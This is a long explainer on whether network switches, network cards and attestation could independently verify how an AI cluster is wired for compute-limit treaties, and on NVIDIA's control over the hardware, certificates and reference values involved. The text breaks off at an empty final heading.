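# NVIDIA's control of AI chips and their networks, and whether the network can be an independent witness to how a cluster is wired

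## Why a regulator would ask the network how an AI cluster is wired

An AI cluster is a group of specialised chips, known as accelerators or GPUs, networked to work on one computation. Training a large model takes thousands of these chips, and they have to exchange partial results every few seconds. A cluster's topology is the pattern of links between its chips, network cards and switches. Engineers use it to decide where to run a job. A regulator or treaty partner might also want to know it, because some proposals for monitoring AI development would treat a small, isolated group of chips more leniently than a large one, and whether a group is isolated depends on its cables.

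Network equipment is an obvious place to look for evidence of how a cluster is wired, because a switch records the devices on its ports, and many recent switches and network cards can sign messages with a built-in key. A topology witness is a device or program that makes a signed statement about connections. But NVIDIA, an American company, often makes the chips, the networks that join them and the processors that guard each server, and its keys certify all of them. A statement from the switch may therefore add little to a statement from the chip. Few researchers have written about whether it does, so any answer rests partly on inference from related work.

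### What a limit on size has to count

In this invented example, a rule bars any operator from running a cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs. An operator has sixteen racks of 72 GPUs and declares them as two separate clusters of eight racks, each with 576 GPUs and therefore under the limit. But undeclared links connect the two halves, so in practice the operator has a single cluster of 1,152. An inspector who counted chips would find nothing wrong, because the operator has told the truth about how many GPUs it has and where they are. The example assumes that each GPU has exactly one port on the network between the racks. Real servers have more ports, but the example is enough to test most kinds of network evidence.

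Executive Order 14110, in force in the United States from October 2023 to January 2025, required owners to report computing clusters above a certain capacity. It counted machines as one cluster if they were in the same data center and connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

The definition in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) avoids this gap. It calls a cluster large if it has the computing power of thousands of high-end chips under one entity's control, even when the chips are spread over many sites. A single owner then gains nothing by splitting a cluster on paper, because all of its chips count together, however they are wired. The wiring still matters if the two halves belong, on paper, to different companies, or if the rule exempts small clusters from closer checks.

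Baker and colleagues want to verify more than wiring. Owners would declare their large clusters and what they use them for, and a verifying party would check that the declarations are accurate and complete. Complete declarations would leave out no large use of a declared cluster and no cluster, whether on a secret site or inside a data center that inspectors already know. The sixteen racks don't fit neatly into either case, because every chip is recorded but the cluster of 1,152 appears in no declaration. Baker and colleagues also point out that a violator will try to get past whichever check is least likely to catch them, so a perfect chip count does not make up for a weak check on how the chips are used together.

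*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a tamper-proof enclosure and a small supervising processor to AI chips. Under this proposal, users who could verify that their chips sit in small clusters, with limited bandwidth to the outside world, might be exempt from proving in detail what they run on them. A data center operator might also want to prove that all the chips it bought are on one network and none has gone to another site.

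Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, want to know where AI chips are, how many there are, and how much data can pass between groups of them. One of their proposals is to arrange chips in pods of 128, with ordinary fast links inside each pod but only about 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second between pods. They derive this limit from Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 2024 model with 405 billion parameters. Each training step takes 6.2 seconds and produces about 810 gigabytes of gradients, the corrections to the model's parameters. Pods that train copies of the model in parallel would each have to send and receive about 131 gigabytes per second, while a pod that only answers users' text queries needs about 85 kilobytes per second. They then allow for known methods that shrink the gradients a hundredfold and exchange them a hundredth as often.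 This reduces the training figure to 13.1 megabytes per second, and they set the limit about a hundred times lower.

By the same arithmetic, the operator of the sixteen racks needs very little hidden wiring. If each half first adds up its own gradients, only one combined copy has to cross in each direction. A standard 400-gigabit cable carries 50 gigabytes per second, so three cables would be enough for a model of that size without compression. With compression, one cable would have thousands of times the necessary capacity. This step is an inference from Scher and Thiergart's numbers, as they do not discuss the case. An inspector would be looking for perhaps three hidden cables among more than a thousand legitimate ones.

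The compressed figure is roughly 105 megabits per second, which an ordinary internet connection can carry. Two clusters with no cable between them could therefore train together over their external connections, so a wiring diagram alone may not show which chips are working together. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of some 5,000 chips might combine in this way, and that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers. Evidence about topology therefore has to cover a data center's external connections, which *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to monitor.

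Scher and Thiergart would enforce their limit with physical inspections and security cameras, which they think is feasible within two years. Signed statements from the network are attractive because they could come daily and without a visit. They are useful only if the devices that produce them can observe the links in question.

### The parts of a cluster

A modern cluster has two networks. The scale-up network is the faster one and joins the chips in one server or rack. NVIDIA's version is called NVLink. The scale-out network joins the servers or racks to one another, and usually runs on InfiniBand, a technology from supercomputing, or Ethernet, a general standard that many companies build equipment for. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists speeds for NVIDIA's H100 chip of about 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink and 128 on the path towards the wider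 network.

| Part | Its job | What it can observe of the wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator (GPU) | Does the calculations | Its own NVLink ports, and data entering or leaving its memory |
| NVLink switch | Joins the GPUs in a rack | Which GPUs in the rack have a working link; nothing on the scale-out network |
| Network card | Connects a server or GPU to the scale-out network | The device at the far end of its own cable, and the addresses on its traffic |
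| DPU (data processing unit) | A network card with its own processor, such as NVIDIA's BlueField, that can control a server's traffic | The same as a network card, with more ability to inspect and log |
| InfiniBand or Ethernet switch | Forwards traffic between servers and other switches | The neighbour on each of its ports, and the volume of traffic there |
| Subnet manager (InfiniBand) or controller (Ethernet) | Software that finds the devices and sets the routes | A map of the whole network it manages, built from the devices' replies |

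*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that each accelerator in a distributed job may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplication, and that only the flow of data between accelerators shows the larger computation. It describes the network card as a strong candidate for monitoring because the card sits on the main path between servers and can read the GPU's memory directly. Operators can also replace the card with another company's, as Amazon does in its racks of 72 NVIDIA GPUs.

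The subnet manager covers the most of the network, but its evidence is the least direct. It sends a query from switch to switch, and each device replies with its identity and the state of its ports, so the resulting map can be no more accurate than those replies. The subnet manager is also the operator's software, and the operator can edit the map before a regulator gets it.

Cloud operators already routinely report the topology of their clusters for commercial reasons. NVIDIA's *Network Transport and Fabric Visibility* sets out what they should provide for each computing node: the switches that connect it to the core of the network, and an identifier for its NVLink domain, the group of GPUs that share one NVLink network. The stated purpose is efficient scheduling. A "switch" in these reports may be a physical box or only a logical grouping, and the specification mentions no signature. That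 is good enough for a scheduler, but a regulator who received the same data would still be relying on the operator's own declaration.

### Remote attestation, step by step

The signing that network devices can already do is part of remote attestation, a procedure in which a device proves to a distant party what it is and what firmware (built-in software) it runs. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) sets out the roles in this procedure. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued it as RFC 9334, an informational document that defines a vocabulary and leaves message formats to other documents.

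The device under examination is the attester. Suppose it is one of the switches in the sixteen racks.

1. The verifier, the party that checks the evidence, sends the switch an unpredictable random number, or nonce. A recording of last month's answer will not contain it.
2. The switch supplies its measurements. When it started up, its root of trust, the part that holds the identity key, computed a fingerprint of the firmware before that firmware began to run. In many devices each layer of software then measures the next.
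3. The switch signs the measurements and the nonce together with its private key. The result is the evidence.
4. The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the switch's key up to the endorser, usually the manufacturer, whose certificate says that the key belongs to a genuine device.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, the published fingerprints of approved firmware. These too usually come from the manufacturer.
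6. The verifier signs a verdict. The relying party, in this case the regulator, decides what to do about it under its own policy.

Birkholz and colleagues explicitly allow one organisation to hold several of these roles. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes a working example for GPUs, in which NVIDIA runs three services: one stores the reference values, one acts as verifier, and one reports revoked certificates. Intel describes a server that pairs Intel processors with an NVIDIA GPU and has two verifiers, Intel's and NVIDIA's.

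The nonce proves that the signature is recent, but the signed values may be much older. Birkholz and colleagues make the signer responsible for ensuring that the values are still current. If a switch recorded its neighbours at start-up and signed the list a month later, the signature would be recent but the list could be out of date. This limit matters more for cables than for firmware, because firmware seldom changes without a restart, while a technician can move a cable in seconds.

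### Genuine, approved and connected

A valid attestation can support three different claims about a device, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

- The device is genuine. The certificate chain supports this.
- The device runs approved firmware. The match between measurements and reference values supports this.
- The device has a link to some other particular device. Nothing in the six steps supports this unless the evidence includes a list of neighbours.

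Today's network equipment attests to its own hardware and software. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* defines attestation as a check on their authenticity and integrity, and covers a recent NVLink switch chip, three generations of network cards and the BlueField-3 DPU. For an NVLink switch system, NVIDIA lists what the signatures cover: the firmware of the switch chip, management controller and host processor, the configuration of a programmable chip, and the boot software and its settings. The list does not include cables.

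Every GPU, network card and switch in the sixteen racks is genuine and runs approved firmware, so each could pass such a check even though the declaration of two separate clusters is false.

Birkholz and colleagues give a more everyday example. A company that uses attestation to guard its network may want to admit only the laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer. Proof that a device is genuine and in good order does not establish where it belongs.

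The connection claim depends on the other two. Unapproved firmware could sign any list of neighbours, and if the key does not belong to a real switch, there may be no ports to list. So the regulator needs all three claims, in order.

RFC 9334 (Birkholz and colleagues) allows attestation evidence to include configuration data. It describes a composite device, such as a router with many slots, in which one "lead Attester" collects evidence from the other parts and produces evidence about the layout of the whole. A subnet manager running on attested hardware might do the same for a cluster, but this would extend the router example, and trust in the entire layout would depend on one signature. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, argues for extending attestation to a whole data center, along with tamper-evident cameras and access controls, so that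 outside parties such as regulators could check how it is configured. Aarne calls the present technologies a patchwork and says that without precise standards, nobody can mandate the result or base an agreement on it.

### Confirming a link from both ends

A signed list of neighbours from one device is weak evidence for any link it lists, because the firmware may be faulty or an attacker may have copied the key. The evidence is stronger when the devices at both ends of a link list each other. For example, switch 3 signs a statement that network card 41 is on its port 12, and card 41 signs a statement that port 12 of switch 3 is at the other end of its cable. Both statements include the verifier's nonce. A false link then requires two false statements, but how much harder that makes forgery depends on whether one stolen key or one faulty program could produce both.

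Even when the statements from two devices match, they show only that messages can travel between the devices, not that a single unbroken cable joins them. A relay in the middle of the cable can pass signed messages through unchanged, and each device will then name the other as its direct neighbour.

The regulator of the sixteen racks has a harder problem, because it wants to know that a link is absent. An undeclared switch does not sign anything, so confirming any number of links does not rule out three more that are unconfirmed.

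One way around this is to account for every port. Suppose each declared device has to sign a list of all its ports, including the empty ones. In a closed cluster, both ends of every link are on the lists, so the live ports pair off with none left over. In each declared half, 576 GPU ports should pair with 576 switch ports, and the remaining live switch ports should pair with one another. If the operator has run three cables from each half to an undeclared switch in the middle, three live ports in each half will have no declared partner, and inspectors will know which ports to check. If the cables run straight from one half to the other, the lists will show links between switches in halves that are supposed to be separate. This method is reasoned from the example, not taken from a published protocol. It works only if the switches list every port. It also assumes one port per GPU, but real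 servers have more ports for storage and management, and each of those could also connect to something outside the declared cluster.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes controlling encryption keys instead of cables. The operator declares a graph of which devices may send data to which. A supervising processor at each device reads the graph and looks up the public keys of the permitted recipients. In one version, it does this by asking an external authority for approval. It then generates a key for the device's outgoing data and sends that key, encrypted, only to those recipients. An undeclared cable could still carry data, but the far end could not decrypt it. In the version with an external authority, the rule could require operators to report every cluster before a job begins.

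The scheme needs a supervising processor on the data path of every accelerator, which existing clusters do not have. Switches that do arithmetic on passing data, as some NVIDIA switches do to add up gradients, would also have to become trusted parts of the scheme. The accelerators' manufacturer would typically supply the table of public keys, although the proposal recommends tables that several parties maintain and compare.

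With present equipment, then, much depends on the switches, because other devices are unlikely to reveal a port that a switch leaves off its list. Each network card can confirm its own cable to the nearest switch, but all 1,152 could report theirs correctly while the three extra cables ran between switches further in. Some cards might register packets addressed to the other half, but if the switches add up the gradients themselves, a card's traffic may go no further than its own switch. The subnet manager has to query the switch to find the port. Only the switches at the two ends of a hidden cable can detect it directly, and in many clusters the company that made them also made the GPUs.

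## How much of an AI cluster NVIDIA supplies

NVIDIA can supply every device in an AI cluster's networks, but buyers can get some of them elsewhere. NVIDIA is the only source of NVLink switches. Several companies sell the Ethernet switches that join racks, and in the sixteen-rack example, the hidden cables run between the switches that join racks. How much a regulator would depend on NVIDIA therefore varies from cluster to cluster.

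| Layer | Main alternatives to NVIDIA | Can a buyer of NVIDIA GPUs use them? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei | Only by buying fewer NVIDIA GPUs |
| NVLink switch | None | No |
| InfiniBand switch | Practically none | No, but Ethernet can replace InfiniBand |
| Ethernet switch | Arista, Cisco, Celestica, Huawei, HPE | Yes |
| Network card | Broadcom, AMD, Intel, the big clouds' own cards | Yes, though NVIDIA designs its systems around its own |
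| DPU | AMD, Intel, the big clouds' own | Yes, with the same reservation |

### A rack from one company

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 comes closest to the single-supplier case. The rack joins 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors through NVLink switches, and it connects to other racks through ConnectX-9 network cards and BlueField-4 DPUs. NVIDIA designed all of these chips, including the main processor, which in many older NVIDIA servers came from Intel or AMD. NVIDIA also sells InfiniBand and Ethernet switches for connecting the racks.

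NVIDIA announced in November 2026 that the rack had shipped. Its data center revenue for the quarter was $107.6 billion, 110 percent more than a year earlier. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) attributes $20 billion of that, nearly a fifth, to the Vera Rubin generation. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026), a summary of the company's filing, lists five clouds receiving it: CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure, Oracle's cloud and Nebius. A delivery doesn't show that NVIDIA also made the switches around the rack, since some clouds, such as Google, have designed their own data center networks for years.

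### Accelerators and NVLink

The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that NVIDIA's chips provided more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, with Google's and Amazon's chips making up much of the rest. NVIDIA's revenue has grown a great deal since then, but this is not evidence of a higher share, because the whole market has grown too. Dell'Oro Group's *Data Center IT Semiconductor and Component Revenue Surged 182 Percent* (2026) gives that growth rate for the market in the second quarter of 2026.

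NVIDIA has no competitor at the next layer, because only NVIDIA makes NVLink switches. A buyer can't replace them with another company's switches, but can avoid them by choosing GPUs on ordinary expansion cards, which communicate much more slowly.

NVIDIA opened part of this system in May 2025 with a licensing programme called NVLink Fusion. It lets companies connect their own main processors directly to NVIDIA GPUs, or add an NVLink port to their own accelerators and install them in NVIDIA-style racks. MediaTek, Marvell, Fujitsu and Qualcomm were among the first partners, and Amazon said in December 2025 that its planned Trainium4 chip would support NVLink Fusion. NVIDIA keeps the design of the link and still supplies the switches. Another company's chip in a Fusion rack might be able to confirm its own connection to the NVIDIA switch, but it could not detect what is connected to the switch's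 other ports.

Companies that don't want NVLink at all have started to use Ethernet inside the rack. Dell'Oro Group's *AI Back-End Ethernet Sales More Than Double in 3Q2026* (2026) describes scale-up Ethernet as entering volume production. ("Back-end" networks connect accelerators to each other rather than to users or storage.) *全球AI後端乙太網路交換器3Q26銷售額倍增* (2026), from the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES, reports large-scale deployment in this layer, where proprietary links used to dominate, and shipments of more than a million ports at the newest speed, 1.6 terabits per second. Cooney's *Arista steps up its Ethernet challenge to Nvidia’s AI scale-up networking fabric* (2026) reports that the switch maker Arista published designs for such networks in October 2026 and announced partnerships with AMD, Arm, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and Qualcomm. Ethernet gives the makers of other accelerators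 an alternative to NVLink, but it doesn't help an operator who wants a different switch inside its existing racks of NVIDIA GPUs.

### How NVIDIA came to own the network

Until 2020 NVIDIA made GPUs and NVLink but almost no equipment for connecting servers. In March 2019 it agreed to buy the Israeli company Mellanox for $6.9 billion, and it completed the purchase in April 2020. Mellanox was the leading maker of InfiniBand equipment and also made ConnectX network cards, Spectrum Ethernet switches and BlueField processors. Most of the devices that might serve as witnesses to how an NVIDIA cluster is wired therefore come from product lines NVIDIA acquired with Mellanox.

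NVIDIA is now almost the only company selling current InfiniBand switches, although InfiniBand is an open specification that any company could in principle build to. Intel bought an InfiniBand business in 2012 but moved on to a different technology, which it later gave up as well. An operator who wants a second supplier has to change to Ethernet.

The European Commission cleared the Mellanox purchase without conditions. China's State Administration for Market Regulation approved it in April 2020 with several, all about sales in China:

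- NVIDIA may not force customers to buy its GPUs and Mellanox's network equipment together, or treat those who buy only one of them worse.
- It has to keep supplying both on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.
- Its GPUs have to keep working with other companies' network equipment, and Mellanox's equipment with other companies' accelerators.

The regulator wrote these conditions to protect competition, but they also protect the option that matters for verifying a cluster, which is to put another company's switches around NVIDIA's GPUs. NVIDIA could apply to have the conditions lifted after six years, from April 2026.

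In December 2024 the same regulator opened an investigation into whether NVIDIA had broken the conditions and China's antimonopoly law. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that NVIDIA had violated the law, but gave almost no detail and said it would investigate further. In November 2025 a White House fact sheet on a trade deal listed an end to China's antitrust investigations of American chip companies among China's commitments. This is the American account of the deal rather than a decision by the Chinese regulator, so the NVIDIA case may still be open. The case may have little practical effect either way. According to secwatch.observer, NVIDIA assumes no revenue from data center computing products in China in its forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027.

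NVIDIA has since bought into other suppliers. In September 2025 it announced a $5 billion investment in Intel, and a month later a $1 billion investment in Nokia, whose products include data center switches. CNBC reported that it also paid more than $900 million to hire the chief executive of Enfabrica, a start-up that designs network chips, and to license its technology. The Intel stake matters because Intel certifies and checks its own processors, so it is one of the few parties that can already vouch for part of an NVIDIA server. But NVIDIA holds under 5 percent of Intel, which gives it a commercial tie but falls far short of control over Intel's keys.

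### A fifth of the Ethernet market, or a seventh

The market research firm IDC counted about $2.1 billion of NVIDIA Ethernet switch sales in the first quarter of 2026. That was 21.5 percent of the data center segment, just ahead of Arista's 20.7 percent. IDC's *NVIDIA Becomes #1 in Datacenter Ethernet Switching* (2026) presents this as the first time NVIDIA has led.

Some reports apply NVIDIA's 21.5 percent share to the wrong total. *NVIDIA Quietly Claims Top Spot In The Datacenter Ethernet Switching Market* (Mujtaba, 2026) puts the data center segment at $15.4 billion, but that figure covers all Ethernet switches, including those in offices and on campuses. The data center segment was $10.0 billion. NVIDIA's 21.5 percent of that is about $2.1 billion, which would be under 14 percent of the $15.4 billion. *As Goes AI Compute, So Goes Ethernet Networking* (Morgan, 2026) divides the market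 as IDC does and adds that the figures cover only switches, not network cards, DPUs or cables.

"First time" is harder to reconcile with IDC's earlier figures. IDC's *Worldwide Ethernet Switch Market Grew 42.1% in the Second Quarter of 2025* (2025) reported that NVIDIA already had the highest share in that quarter, with $2.3 billion in revenue and a 25.9 percent share. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Takes The Commanding Lead In Datacenter Ethernet Switching* also concluded from this data that NVIDIA led, with Cisco far behind at $1.26 billion.

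The most likely explanation is that IDC has revised its series. It now reports that NVIDIA's sales grew by 192.7 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, which implies sales of about $0.7 billion a year earlier. But IDC's *Worldwide Ethernet Switch Market Grew 32.3% in the First Quarter of 2025* (2025) put those earlier sales at $1.46 billion, about twice as much. The total for all companies has shrunk by a similar amount, from the $11.7 billion IDC originally gave for early 2025 to the roughly $11.0 billion implied by its latest growth rate. So the revision seems to be almost entirely in NVIDIA's sales. If IDC also reduced its figure for the second quarter of 2025, its claim about a first may be correct on the new figures. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and it makes any trend in NVIDIA's share doubtful. IDC's *Ethernet switch market size and growth* (2026) puts that share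 at only 15.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025, behind Arista's 19 percent.

IDC's segment includes many data centers that do no AI work, so it is only a rough guide to the clusters a regulator would care about. Dell'Oro Group's figures cover AI clusters specifically, and they show that NVIDIA is a large supplier of switches but far from the only one. In the third quarter of 2025, Ethernet made up more than two thirds of switch sales in AI clusters, and NVIDIA and Celestica, a Canadian contract manufacturer, together had nearly half of those Ethernet sales. Other companies therefore had more than half of Ethernet sales, or over a third of all switch sales in AI clusters, even if every InfiniBand sale is credited to NVIDIA. Celestica's sales add to the share that NVIDIA did not supply.

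Both firms attribute each switch to the company that sells it, which isn't always the company that designed the chip inside. Cisco sells some switches with NVIDIA chips, and many Arista and Celestica switches contain Broadcom chips. A buyer who chooses different brands may therefore still get chips from the same designer.

### What a buyer can mix

Standard Ethernet lets an operator connect NVIDIA GPUs through another company's switches, and the largest operators do so routinely. Amazon also replaces the network cards. No good public figure exists for NVIDIA's share of network cards or DPUs in AI clusters. The share is probably high outside the biggest clouds, because NVIDIA's standard systems come with ConnectX cards.

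NVIDIA's networking chief, Gilad Shainer, argues that operators should not want to mix suppliers. In his view, a network has to be engineered as part of the computer, and anything else is a "server farm". SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia’s AI networking moat is real* (2026) accepts NVIDIA's technical lead and tests its claim to be open. Spectrum-X, NVIDIA's Ethernet system for AI, uses standard protocols and can run several companies' switch operating systems. The analysis treats this openness as real but not decisive, because much of the performance comes from how the GPUs, cards, switches and software work together. If an operator replaces one of those parts, the cluster will still work but may be slower. It is hard to establish how much slower, because the performance figures come from NVIDIA.

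IDC sees the same pull in the sales data. Its analyst Paul Nicholson attributes NVIDIA's rise to deals that established network companies can't match by selling switches alone. If he is right, buyers will still be able to choose another Ethernet supplier in principle, but more of them will take NVIDIA's package.

The mix of suppliers in a cluster may also depend on the buyer's size. Of NVIDIA's $107.6 billion in data center revenue, $60.1 billion came from hyperscale companies, the largest cloud operators, according to secwatch.observer. These companies have the engineers to build a mixed network. The other $47.5 billion came from smaller AI clouds, industry and other enterprises, and it grew by 195 percent in a year. Nobody has published a breakdown of which customers buy complete NVIDIA systems, but a young cloud company with few networking staff has the most reason to. A regulator might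 find more variety in the largest clusters than in medium-sized ones.

### Google, Amazon and Huawei

Avoiding NVIDIA altogether doesn't give an operator several suppliers. Google's TPU accelerators communicate over a link Google designed. In its larger systems, they connect through Google's own optical switches, which use mirrors to change the connections between groups of chips. One pod of its Ironwood generation joins 9,216 TPUs. Amazon designs the Trainium accelerator, the NeuronLink connections between Trainium chips, the network cards and the protocol that runs between servers.

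Huawei's position is the most like NVIDIA's, because it sells complete systems to other operators. Its CloudMatrix 384 uses Huawei's own interconnect to join 384 of its Ascend accelerators, along with its Kunpeng processors. Huawei is also an established maker of Ethernet switches. IDC put its switch sales at $895 million in the first quarter of 2026, or 5.8 percent of the whole market. A treaty partner trying to verify a Chinese cluster could easily find that one Chinese company had made everything in it.

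A rule aimed only at NVIDIA would miss all of these clusters. They would also be harder to verify, because Google and Amazon run the clusters they design. An inspector at a TPU site would be asking for evidence from devices that the inspected company had designed itself. NVIDIA sells most of its equipment to other companies, so the company that built a switch is usually not the one being inspected.

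## Whose keys certify NVIDIA's chips, switches and network cards

The operator of an NVIDIA cluster owns the equipment but not the keys that certify it. Certificates for the GPUs, NVLink switches, network cards and DPUs all trace back to NVIDIA, which also publishes the reference values and runs a service that checks the evidence. Other parties certify a few keys, but their certificates prove less than a regulator would want. NVIDIA has one tool that checks how devices are linked, but it works only inside a single server.

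### From the device key to NVIDIA's root

In a certificate chain, the holder of each key signs a certificate for the key below it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's GPUs, traces the five certificates in a GPU's chain. The first is NVIDIA's root certificate, the second is for the GPU model, and the third is for the provisioner, the authority that certifies individual GPUs. The fourth is for the device identity key, which NVIDIA fuses into the chip, and the fifth is for the attestation key, which signs the GPU's reports.

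The GPU derives its attestation key at start-up from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware would produce a different key. The GPU supplies the last two certificates, and NVIDIA's driver supplies the other three. Because an attacker may control the driver, the verifier discards the driver's copy of the root certificate and uses its own.

The network cards are certified in much the same way. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Certificates* describes a chain with six levels. The top three certificates are part of the card's firmware image, and the factory writes the fourth into protected memory. The card generates the last two each time it starts. One contains a fingerprint of the hardware configuration and the first firmware to run, and the other contains a fingerprint of the main firmware. NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* gives the same six levels for the DPU. A BlueField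 also has a management controller with its own root of trust, so a verifier has to query the card twice to cover all of it, as NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* explains.

An NVLink switch tray has some signing keys in external roots of trust, each of which protects one component, and another in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security chip in many computers. NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* (2026) traces the TPM's attestation key to a factory's certificate authority, then to a TPM authority at NVIDIA's headquarters, and finally to the company's root.

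| Device | Chain from the root down | Root |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | Root, model, provisioner, device identity, attestation key | NVIDIA |
| NVLink switch tray, external roots of trust | Root, then further certificates down to each root of trust | NVIDIA |
| NVLink switch tray, TPM | Root, TPM authority, factory authority, attestation key | NVIDIA |
| ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9, BlueField-3 | Three certificates in the firmware image, one from the factory, two generated at start-up | NVIDIA |

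The certificate chains all lead back to NVIDIA, but not always to the same root key. The TPM in a GB200-generation tray has a certificate under the "NVIDIA Identity Root CA". For the newer Vera Rubin tray, NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists a different root, the "NVIDIA Platform Identity CA", with at least four authorities beneath it. Reference values have a separate root, according to NVIDIA's *COSE Validation*. Someone who stole one of these root keys could not automatically forge certificates for every product. But the separation is internal to NVIDIA, and a regulator cannot check how strict it is.

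### What a GB200 switch tray signs

GB200 is the generation of NVIDIA racks before Vera Rubin, with 72 Blackwell GPUs joined by NVLink switches. The switches come in trays, and each tray is a small computer with its own processor and operating system. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists the parts of a tray that can sign evidence:

| Part that signs | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Root of trust for the management controller | The controller's firmware |
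| Root of trust for a programmable chip (FPGA) | The chip's configuration file |
| Root of trust for the host processor | The firmware that starts the processor |
| A root of trust for each of the two switch chips | The switch chip's firmware |
| TPM | The operating system's boot loaders and some start-up settings |

Each component with a root of trust stores two copies of its firmware. The root of trust measures both copies and its own firmware.

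The management controller is a small processor that runs even when the rest of the tray is off. It collects the results from the roots of trust as follows:

1. The verifier logs in to the controller through a dedicated Ethernet port and requests a list of the parts that can sign.
2. For each part, it downloads the certificate chain in slot 0, which is NVIDIA's.
3. It sends a nonce and asks for all of the part's measurements.
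4. The controller forwards the request inside the tray, and the part's root of trust signs the measurements and the nonce.
5. The verifier downloads the signed result and compares it with NVIDIA's reference values.

The controller can't supply the TPM's evidence. For that, the verifier has to contact the switch's operating system over a different network port.

An operator who tampered with the controller could not change a signed result without invalidating the signature, but could stop it from reaching the verifier. The operator also controls the login, so a regulator would need either an account on every tray or a way to pass its requests through the operator. The regulator would also have to supply its own nonce, because one of NVIDIA's two interfaces makes the nonce optional and the management controller generates one if none is supplied.

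The TPM's evidence is less complete than it appears in the table. NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements* (2025) lists eight registers that hold measurements from the start-up process, but NVIDIA publishes reference values for only two of them, which cover the core boot firmware and the secure boot policy (the rules on whose software may start). It publishes none for the register that covers the boot loaders, so a verifier can check that the tray enforces rules about what may start, but can't use NVIDIA's values to check which boot loader did start. This gap would matter if the switch's operating system compiled a list of neighbours, because the regulator would want to know exactly which software had written it. An inspector could record the register's value on a tray known to be in order and compare it with other trays, but would have to repeat this after each update.

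None of these measurements covers a port or a cable, so if a technician moved the tray's connections, the results should stay the same.

NVIDIA could not easily fix this by publishing more reference values. NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements* explains that the values describe a firmware release and leave out anything specific to one device, such as a serial number, so one set can serve every tray that runs the release. Wiring differs between clusters, so a signed list of connections would have to be checked against the operator's declaration or an inspector's plan of the site instead. NVIDIA does not discuss this, but it follows from how the values work. A regulator who wanted evidence about wiring would therefore have to take over part of the publisher's job of providing reference values.

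### Four roles in one company

NVIDIA manufactures its networking products and describes itself as both their endorser and the provider of their reference values. Its Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) also acts as a verifier for GPUs and NVLink switches. Some of these roles would be easier for someone else to take over than others.

NRAS is the easiest to replace. NVIDIA's software has a local mode, in which the customer's computer checks the evidence instead of sending it to NRAS. NVIDIA also says it supports customers who want to write their own verifiers. A regulator that wrote its own would no longer have to trust NVIDIA's verdicts or reveal to NVIDIA, through NRAS, which devices it was checking. But the verifier would still need NVIDIA's root certificate to confirm that a device is genuine, NVIDIA's reference values to check the firmware, and NVIDIA's list of revoked certificates to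 check whether a key has been withdrawn.

The reference values are at least public. A wiki page from an IETF working group shows how anyone can query NVIDIA's service for a list of products and download the file for a particular firmware release. The list includes GPU drivers and firmware, network card firmware and NVLink switch firmware. The page's example is a file for a ConnectX-7 card, which contains five measurements and a link to the certificate of the key that signed it. NVIDIA issued this certificate to itself, and it is valid until the end of 2039. A regulator could archive every file and notice if NVIDIA later changed one. According to NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide*, users can also choose the address from which the local verifier fetches its reference files, so a regulator could run its own copy of the service, though the files would still need NVIDIA's signature.

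A regulator cannot learn what firmware does from its fingerprint. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* illustrates how little outsiders can find out. Its researchers scanned the control registers of an H100 GPU after switching on its confidential mode, which is supposed to hide most of them from the host computer. They could still read non-zero values from 1,042 fields. NVIDIA has published no specification for the registers, so the researchers could not establish what these fields were for or whether leaving them readable was safe.

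An NVIDIA advisory describes how genuine GPUs could fail attestation in ordinary operation. Hopper GPUs can repair faulty memory channels, and the repair changes some of the hardware measurements that attestation checks. With drivers older than version 550.127.05, a repaired GPU could fail even though nobody had tampered with it. NVIDIA said that the failures were not a security problem and that a newer driver would recognise the change. This is probably true, but a verifier outside the company would have seen only a mismatch and would have had to rely on NVIDIA to learn whether it was harmless.

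Intel's attestation service depends on NVIDIA in the same way. When a customer submits evidence from a server with an Intel processor and NVIDIA GPUs, Intel checks the processor's evidence itself and forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS (Intel, 2026). Intel then checks that NRAS signed the reply and copies NVIDIA's verdict into its own certificate of the result. If NRAS is unavailable, Intel issues no result at all.

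Intel calls its own service and NRAS "two independent verifiers", but Intel's service checks the processor and NRAS checks the GPUs, so neither device is checked twice. Intel also offers a local component that can check the GPU evidence without NRAS, but it still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. Each request can cover at most eight GPUs, so checking the sixteen racks would take 144 requests, and the results would not show whether the 144 groups belonged to one cluster or two.

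### Certificates from other parties

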